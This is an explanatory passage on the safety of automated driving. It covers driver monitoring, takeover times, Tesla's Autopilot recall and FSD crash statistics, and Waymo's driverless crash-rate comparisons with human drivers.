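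After the crash, Uber brought back the second employee, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift and left Volvo's emergency braking on. A new camera system alerted operators who looked away for several seconds and reported them to a supervisor. Uber also changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the woman.

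### Crashing with eyes on the hazard

A camera can make drivers look at the road, but looking is not enough to solve the problem. Victor and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested this at Volvo in three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. Each driver supervised a highly reliable automated car for 30 minutes as it followed another vehicle. That vehicle then pulled out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag that the driver had to respond to.

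The researchers reminded drivers to supervise and told them about the system's limits and their responsibility. The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Yet 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) crashed into an object they were looking straight at.

These drivers saw the hazard but did not realise in time that they had to act. The car had handled everything for half an hour, so it was natural to expect it to handle this too. In an example with invented numbers, a car is travelling at 20 m/s when a stationary vehicle appears 80 metres ahead. Braking at 6 m/s² takes 33 metres, and the car travels another 10 while the driver moves a foot to the brake. That leaves 37 metres, or 1.8 seconds, to decide, so a driver who waits two seconds for the car to brake by itself will hit the vehicle.

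The 28% figure comes from a rare and difficult surprise staged by the researchers, so it isn't a crash rate for everyday driving. Because only 76 drivers took part, the true share in the same test could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 39%. But the experiment is strong evidence that a driver can look at the road without being ready to drive. Victor and colleagues concluded that an engaged driver must not only watch the road but also understand the need to act.

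This result is harder to dismiss than the Tempe crash. Uber could have fired an operator for watching television, but the Volvo drivers were following their instructions.

### How long a takeover takes

Drivers need time to take over even when they know they must. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of 129 studies. The average takeover time was about 2.7 seconds, but the averages in individual experiments ranged from less than one second to almost 20. Drivers took longer if they were holding a device or doing something that made them look away. They responded faster in urgent situations and when the alert used sound or vibration.

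At 30 m/s (108 km/h), a car covers 81 metres in 2.7 seconds. A Level 2 driver may also get no alert. Takeover time usually measures how long drivers take to first brake or steer, not whether they choose the right response. The plant operators Bainbridge described needed time to understand the plant as well as to reach the controls.

### What a car can detect about its driver

The older way to monitor a driver is to measure steering torque, the small turning force that hands put on the wheel. This can detect that somebody is touching the wheel, but not where they are looking. The system can therefore miss a driver who is reading a message with a hand on the wheel, or wrongly flag an attentive driver who is holding it lightly.

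Drivers interviewed for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* described both problems. One sometimes forgot to nudge the wheel while listening to music or making a phone call, until the system beeped and shut off. Another struggled to prove his hands were on the wheel without accidentally turning off Tesla's Autopilot. Nudging a wheel on request is also much like keeping Bainbridge's log, since people can do it without thinking about the road.

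A camera facing the driver can detect closed eyes or a head bent over a phone. GM introduced one with Super Cruise in 2017, and Tesla has used a cabin camera as its main monitor since 2024, according to Digital Trends (2026). Tesla's owner's manual warns that this monitoring does not work in poor light or when the camera can't see the driver's eyes.

A camera that can see a driver's eyes clearly still can't show what the driver is thinking. Mobility Engineering's *Volvo Leads the Shift to ‘Driver Understanding’* (2022) explains that the monitors then on sale tracked only gaze and head position. Volvo said its EX90 would also look for drivers who were watching the road but thinking about something else. That would be useful, but it might not catch a driver who is concentrating on a hazard and waiting for the car to brake.

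### Alerts and lockouts

Most systems respond to inattention in stages. They might show a message, then sound a chime, then slow the car, and finally lock out a driver who keeps ignoring the warnings.

The timing of the first alert matters. In Tempe the operator's last look away from the road lasted five seconds. A monitor that waited five seconds would have alerted her just as she looked up, too late to avoid the crash. An alert after two seconds would have come four seconds before impact, which was enough time to stop if she responded quickly. But a two-second limit would also alert drivers who were checking a mirror or looking for a side street.

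A better way to monitor drivers like her is to add up the time they spend looking away from the road. Someone who spends a third of a trip looking at the centre console is not supervising, even if each look is short. A monitor that tracked the total could have stopped the trip long before the crash.

DiMatteo and colleagues examine the trade-off between missing inattentive drivers and raising false alarms, which resembles the trade-off for Tesla's visibility alerts. They criticise researchers for usually treating the two errors as equally bad. They think designers should accept many false alarms to catch more inattentive drivers if the alert stays effective when it sounds often, as some aircraft alerts do. This makes most sense for sleep, because missing a sleeping driver is so dangerous.

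Lockouts give drivers a reason to cooperate, but if a car switches off the assistance when it detects that its driver is drowsy, a drowsy person has to drive by hand. It is safer for the car to pull over first, or to apply the lockout to the next trip.

Drivers may obey alerts without becoming more attentive. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported on 14 people who drove with Tesla's Autopilot for about a month. They learned to respond before the alerts escalated, but they looked away and did other things more often around the time of the alerts. The longer they used Autopilot, the sooner they took their hands off the wheel again. The study was small. It also looked at torque-based monitoring, and a good camera might do better.

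Some drivers deliberately defeat the monitoring, and others fall asleep. Digital Trends reports that a US congressman has cited 43 videos of drivers who appeared to be sleeping. In July 2026, somebody filmed a driver in British Columbia who seemed to be asleep at about 100 km/h with two children in the car.

### The recall of two million Teslas

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot, Tesla's simpler Level 2 system, in August 2021, after 11 crashes at emergency scenes with warning lights, flares or cones. The investigation led to a recall of 2,031,220 cars in December 2023 because Autopilot's controls did not do enough to prevent misuse. Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but carried out the recall.

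The remedy was a software update that made visual alerts more prominent, made the steering feature (Autosteer) simpler to turn on and off, and added checks on the driver. It also let the car suspend Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

These changes address drivers who ignore the system's demands, but more prominent alerts can't help if the monitor doesn't detect that the driver is distracted. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla driver using self-driving mode slammed into police cruiser in Orange County* (2024), NHTSA's investigation concerned a monitor that measured torque on the wheel. Even after the update, torque doesn't show whether the driver is paying attention.

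In April 2024 NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ24009, citing its own tests of updated cars and crashes involving cars that already had the update. Digital Trends' October 2026 timeline lists no outcome for the query. As with Waymo's school bus update, judging the remedy requires comparing rates before and after it, in this case the rate of inattentive driving per mile.

In June 2024 a Tesla hit a parked police car in Fullerton, California, at the scene of a fatal crash. An officer standing outside the police car jumped out of the way. Police said the Tesla's driver admitted using his phone while the car was in what he called self-driving mode. They did not confirm whether this was Autopilot or FSD, so the crash is weak evidence about the recall.

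### Ratings and European rules

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety rated the safeguards of 14 partly automated systems in March 2024. None earned a good rating, which required a system to monitor both the driver's gaze and hands, escalate its alerts quickly and lock out drivers who ignored them. The institute rated one Lexus system acceptable, GM's Super Cruise and a Nissan system marginal, and the other 11 poor, including Autopilot and FSD.

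The Teslas tested had software from before the December 2023 recall, so their ratings are out of date. The ratings also assess how a system is designed, not how many crashes its drivers have. But they show that weak monitoring was an industry-wide problem.

Since July 2026 the European Union has required every new car to warn a driver who looks away for more than 3.5 seconds at speeds above 50 km/h, or for more than 6 seconds at 20 to 50 km/h. In the Tempe crash, such a warning would have sounded about 2.5 seconds before impact. The operator would have had to look up and brake within about half a second to stop in time, although braking later would still have made the impact less severe.

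United Nations rules for Level 2 systems, which European countries apply, go further. The car must monitor the driver's engagement, escalate its alerts and eventually stop if the driver does not respond. It must also be able to lock a driver who stays disengaged for too long out of the system. These requirements make sense for drivers who are asleep or reading, but they would not have helped most of the Volvo drivers who crashed, because those drivers were already looking at the road.

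The Dutch vehicle authority provisionally approved FSD in April 2026, and an EU-wide vote could take place in December at the earliest. After Germany's transport ministry called the name misleading, Tesla offered to sell the system in Europe as "Tesla Assisted Driving", but it has kept the name Full Self-Driving in the United States.

### What Tesla tells its drivers

Monitoring has to counteract what the driver already believes about the car. NHTSA therefore also asked Tesla about 15 marketing claims and public statements in its letter of 2 July 2026 about poor visibility. Tesla had to say whether each one was accurate, whether it implied more automation than the system has, and whether Tesla would revise it.

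In December 2025, for example, somebody asked Elon Musk about texting while using FSD, and he replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". He also shared a video of a driver who makes espresso, moves the seat back out of reach of the steering wheel and suggests he could take a nap. Tesla's website uses the phrase "Drives for You", with a footnote in smaller print about active supervision.

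NHTSA's letter contains questions, not findings, and no evidence that any of these statements caused a crash. But the statements could plausibly make drivers less attentive. In the Volvo experiment, some drivers expected the car to act despite clear instructions, so a company that encourages this expectation will probably make the problem worse.

In the letter, NHTSA also asked Tesla to list every activity and hand position it allows drivers while they use FSD, and to explain how these affect their ability to take over. If Tesla allows a driver to hold a coffee, for example, it should know how much longer she takes to grab the wheel. NHTSA also asked for Tesla's data on reaction times.

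Two of the requests concern the system's design. NHTSA asked how FSD keeps drivers engaged when the monitor is not issuing alerts, and which kinds of misuse Tesla considered during development. The first question deals most directly with Bainbridge's problem. An alert can restore a driver's attention after it lapses, but giving the driver something useful to do might prevent the lapse, which is one attraction of the shared-control designs from Toyota and MIT.

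### Asleep on Interstate 80

Late on 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove at freeway speed into a closed section of Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car. The two officers inside, who were dealing with an earlier fatal crash, were seriously injured. Flares and cones marked the four closed lanes, according to CBS News' *Video shows Tesla hit CHP car on I-80 in Fairfield*. The Tesla's 22-year-old driver, who had minor injuries, told investigators that he had been asleep and that FSD was on.

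If his account is true, FSD did not stop for cones, flares and emergency lights, and the monitoring did not wake him or stop the car in time. The crash would also closely resemble those that led NHTSA to investigate Autopilot five years earlier, although FSD is a different product.

His statement is the main evidence so far. His admission that he was asleep is fairly credible because it counts against him, but he has an obvious reason to say the car was driving. Investigators have not independently confirmed that FSD was on at impact. The highway patrol has not released the car's model or software version. It also has not said whether the car sounded any alerts, whether he responded to them or whether he faces charges, according to Infobae's *Un Tesla chocó contra una patrulla en California mientras su conductor dormía* (2026).

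Two months earlier, on 22 August, a Tesla crossed the median of a highway in Vineland, New Jersey, hit an oncoming SUV and killed its driver. Police said the Tesla's driver had lost control. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) found that Tesla's own report to NHTSA marked its driver assistance as "Verified Engaged". Carmakers have to report fatal crashes if such a system was on at any time in the last 30 seconds before impact, so this entry alone does not establish what the system was doing when the car left its lane. It also does not show whether the driver was watching the road.

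The Fairfield car's data could show which of three things happened. If FSD was off, this was an ordinary crash by a driver who fell asleep. If it was on and alerts sounded, the car should have slowed down when he did not respond. If it was on and no alert sounded, the monitor failed to detect a sleeping driver, who is much easier to detect than one who is looking at the road and expecting the car to brake.

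## The crash records of driverless and supervised cars

Crashes such as those in Tempe and Fairfield show how a car and its driver can fail, but not how often. To measure that, researchers divide the number of crashes by the miles driven and compare the result with the rate for human drivers. Waymo and Tesla both publish such comparisons and report far fewer crashes per mile than human drivers have, but Waymo's evidence is much stronger.

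### Waymo's 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. The company compares their crashes on ordinary streets with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from its published percentages.

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo's cars | Reduction |
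|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |

These figures include crashes that were the other driver's fault and injuries to people outside the Waymo. Three serious crashes is too far below 58 for luck to explain the gap, even though the count is small. Waymo may have missed a few, because it marks the severity as unknown when it cannot get the police report. If it missed three, the reduction would still be about 90%.

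The benefit is greatest at junctions, where Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles when 404 were expected. It is smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 when 169 were expected. A car can avoid many junction crashes by never running a red light, but it can do less to stop an inattentive driver from hitting it from behind.

### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo starts with police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties it serves. It keeps only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes, so a collision between two human drivers counts twice. This is fair because the total mileage includes both drivers' miles.

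Waymo then makes two adjustments. The first accounts for crashes that nobody reports to the police, which NHTSA estimates are 32% of injury crashes. Waymo divides the injury rate for human drivers by 0.68, which raises it by almost half. Without this adjustment, its 82% reduction would be about 74%. It does not make this adjustment to the benchmarks for airbags and serious injuries.

The second adjustment weights the human miles to match where Waymo drives in each city. Suppose human drivers have one crash per million miles in the suburbs and five in the centre, and do 90% of their driving in the suburbs. Their average is 1.4. A taxi fleet that does half its driving in the centre should be compared with a rate of 3, the rate human drivers would have on the same mix of streets.

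Waymo's newest peer-reviewed study, *Do time of day and day of week matter* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues), also compares its cars with humans driving at the same times. It used traffic data to estimate how much people drive at each hour. Between midnight and 4 a.m., human crash rates were two to five times the average on weekdays and up to six times at weekends. Waymo's cars do four times as large a share of their driving overnight as human drivers, according to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026). Over 127 million miles to September 2025, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than the matched human benchmark (95% confidence interval 77% to 88%) and 90% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries (78% to 100%).

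Late-night crash rates are high partly because some drivers are drunk or exhausted. The study therefore compares a Waymo with the average driver at that hour, not with a sober, attentive driver, who would be closer to Britain's "careful and competent" standard. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive.

The age of the human-driven cars used for comparison matters less. In an insurance study that Waymo cites, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars overall, and 90% fewer than those from model years 2018 to 2021.

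### An outside check

Waymo wrote or took part in the studies above. In *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports on 736 crashes of highly automated cars from several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one. They answered yes or maybe for only 22% of the crashes.

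Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these more serious crashes in about 50 million miles to the end of 2024, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers had. They had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile. The researchers thought the Waymo was, or might have been, the main cause of 10 of the 64. Those judgements are subjective and the mileage still comes from Waymo, but the researchers found almost the same reduction in injury crashes without adjusting for unreported crashes.

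Results for single cities depend more on the benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found a rate of 1.27 across the wider urban area. Waymo's figures show a 90% reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers, and Teoh and colleagues' figures show a reduction of about 76%.

Nearly half of the Waymos in the 64 crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. This probably explains little of the reduction, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and crashes with airbag deployments fell just as much.

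Waymo's driverless cars are now known to be safer than human drivers, as measured by injuries, on the city streets where they operate. In January, Zipper (2026) argued in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that this was still unknown. David Harkey, president of IIHS, calls the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" in the institute's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The result does not automatically extend to freeways, new cities or other companies.

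### The child in Santa Monica

A low crash rate does not show whether a car drove carefully enough before a particular crash. At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo was leaving an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, where it had just dropped off a passenger. A nine-year-old girl got out of a car queuing in the opposite lane and hurried across the road from behind a large SUV. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the Waymo was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph school zone. It braked but hit her. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

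Waymo says the car had slowed to less than 6 mph before it hit the child, and that its peer-reviewed model shows a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph, according to McGraw Hill's *Child Hit by Waymo Self-Driving Car* (2026). An impact at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph.

The claim is plausible because it requires only a small difference in reaction time. Assuming both drivers brake at 8 m/s², the claim holds if the human starts braking just 2 metres later, which is about a quarter of a second at 17 mph.

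But the model puts the human in the same situation as the Waymo, and a careful driver might have been going more slowly. Braking from 17 mph to 6 mph takes the same distance as braking from about 16 mph to a stop. A 15 mph zone had ended 40 feet before the crash site. If the Waymo had been going 15 mph and had started braking at the same point, it would have stopped just short of the girl.

Five days after the crash, NHTSA opened an investigation, PE26001, to examine whether the car showed appropriate caution near a school at drop-off time (*ODI Resume*, 2026). Comparing reaction times cannot answer that question.

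### How many miles without a death?

Waymo does not yet publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it says it has not driven far enough. The rule of three gives a rough idea of how far is enough. If a fleet's true rate is r fatal crashes per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is:

P(no fatal crash) = e^(−rn)

This chance falls to 5% when rn is about 3. So if a fleet has driven n miles without a fatal crash, we can be 95% confident that its true rate is below 3/n fatal crashes per mile.

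In the areas that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or one every 45 million miles. To show a lower rate, a driverless fleet would need to drive three times as far, about 136 million miles, without a fatal crash. A fleet with half the human rate would have only a 22% chance of doing so.

Waymo has driven twice the distance, but one of its cars has been involved in a fatal crash. In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and fell into the road, where another car hit and killed the rider, according to the Arizona Daily Star's *Data*. The Waymo may have done nothing wrong, but the figures for human drivers also include those who were not at fault.

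Human drivers would have about six fatal crashes in 271 million miles. If Waymo's cars have been involved in only one, the chance of doing that well by luck is less than 2%. If they have been involved in two, the chance is about 6%, which is above the usual 5% cutoff for statistical significance. A single crash could therefore change the conclusion, so Waymo is right to wait.

The required distance also depends on the city. Waymo found that human drivers on ordinary streets in Memphis were involved in fatal crashes 8.4 times as often as those in Boston. A fleet in Boston would therefore need to drive 8.4 times as far as one in Memphis to pass the same test. Waymo's software also changes while the fleet covers that distance, and the record of old versions provides little evidence about a defect in a new one.

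### Tesla's advantage, from seven times to two and a half

Tesla reports the average distance between "major collisions", roughly those severe enough to set off airbags or other restraints. EVANNEX, a seller of Tesla accessories, reported the latest US figures in July 2026. They are 5.5 million miles with FSD on and 2.2 million for Teslas driven by hand. The fuller set of figures below dates from February and comes from Teslarati (2026) and Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026).

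| Who is driving | Miles per major collision | FSD's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| FSD with a supervising driver | 5.3 million | |
| Driver alone, Tesla with active safety features | 2.2 million | 2.4 times |
| Driver alone, Tesla without them | 855,000 | 6.2 times |
| US average | 660,000 | 8 times |

Tesla has advertised "85% less crashes", according to Senator Markey's office. That would mean driving about seven times as far between crashes, slightly less than the table's ratio for the US average. Compared with other Teslas with active safety features, the distance between crashes is only about two and a half times as long, even on the July figures.

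A manually driven Tesla with active safety features already goes 3.3 times as far between major collisions as the average American vehicle, so most of FSD's reported advantage does not come from FSD itself. Teslas are usually newer than the average vehicle, and their owners may differ from the average driver in age, income and habits.

The US average also counts different crashes. Tesla calculates it from crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle was towed, and it counts every vehicle involved. A car with a dented bumper therefore counts if the other car was towed, even if no airbag went off in either. This makes the average driver look worse. Unreported crashes have the opposite effect, and Tesla acknowledges that its estimate could be too high or too low.

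### Why two and a half may still be too high

Comparing Teslas with Teslas removes the differences between vehicles, but drivers still choose when to turn FSD on. They may use it on a clear motorway and drive by hand in heavy rain or through a confusing junction.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose FSD makes no difference to safety, and a Tesla has one major collision every 4 million miles on easy trips and one every million miles on hard trips, with or without FSD.

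| | Share of easy miles | Share of hard miles | Miles per major collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSD on | 90% | 10% | 3.1 million |
| Driven by hand | 40% | 60% | 1.4 million |

FSD appears more than twice as safe, although it has prevented no crashes. The bias could also make FSD look less safe than it is, if people turn it on when they are tired.

In its submission to European regulators, Tesla reports 40% to 69% fewer major collisions with FSD than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features, depending on the class of road. Differences in road type alone therefore don't explain the difference in collisions, but weather, traffic and the driver's condition can still differ on the same road.

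As with Automatic Collision Evasion, random selection would give a much better answer. Tesla could choose at random who gets its free FSD trials and count all of those owners' crashes, with FSD on or off, so that their choice of when to use it would not bias the result.

Tesla's crash data may also be incomplete. The visibility investigation revealed that Tesla had told NHTSA it could not consistently identify every crash with FSD on. If it misses more crashes with FSD than without, FSD's advantage shrinks further. Waymo lists the federal report number of each crash it counts, so outsiders can check its totals.

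The definition of a crash can make a safety record look better or worse. Companies must report many bumps that ordinary drivers never would, which can make their cars look worse than human drivers. Tesla's robotaxis in Austin had 14 reported crashes in roughly 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles, according to Fortune (2026). Tesla estimates that the average driver has a minor collision every 229,000 miles, so the robotaxis' crash rate appears four times as high. If only 22% of the 14 crashes were serious enough for a police report, as in the institute's sample, about three remain, which is about as many as human drivers in the institute's study would have had over that distance. But three crashes are too few to judge a fleet, and the true share may be higher than 22% because NHTSA stopped requiring reports of the most trivial contacts in June 2025.

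Researchers can't calculate a crash rate for companies that don't publish their mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead. This comparison can show whether junction crashes make up a smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers', but not whether driverless cars crash less often overall.

### One record for the software, one for the pair

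Waymo's crash figures are not directly comparable with Tesla's, because Waymo's cover cars with nobody at the wheel, while Tesla's figures for FSD reflect the combined performance of the car and its driver. Whenever a driver takes the wheel and prevents a crash, FSD's record is better than it would have been without the driver.

Suppose that every 50,000 miles, system A makes a mistake that would cause a crash, and its drivers catch 99% of these mistakes. It will crash once every 5 million miles. System B makes such a mistake only every 500,000 miles, but it has no driver to catch it, so every mistake causes a crash. A crashes a tenth as often as B because of its drivers, even though its software makes ten times as many of these mistakes.

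Tesla's 5.5 million miles therefore can't show that FSD is ready to drive alone. Waymo's record contains no comparison with supervised Waymos, so it can't rule out that a supervising driver would help.

The two companies also measure different things on different roads. Waymo's cars have a crash that sets off an airbag in any vehicle about every 3.4 million miles, and one that sets off their own airbags about every 20 million. Waymo looks worse than FSD on the first figure and much better on the second. Both figures come from city streets, whereas FSD's average includes motorways, which usually have fewer crashes per mile.

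### What a crash count leaves out

These records leave out traffic violations that don't end in a crash, because the institute's study covers only collisions (Streetsblog SF, 2026). Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses dozens of times without hitting a child, so those violations did not affect its crash rate. They still matter because each one put children in danger, and the next one may injure somebody.

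The crash records also largely leave out the harm caused by blocked roads. Waymo counts a crash if another car runs into its stopped car, but leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police data do not include untouched vehicles either. The records would not include the harm if a stalled Waymo taxi made two other drivers swerve into each other or held up an ambulance during a blackout.

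Waymo's comparison also leaves out freeways, where its cars drove into closed lanes. The company says it has driven too few freeway miles so far for a statistical one.
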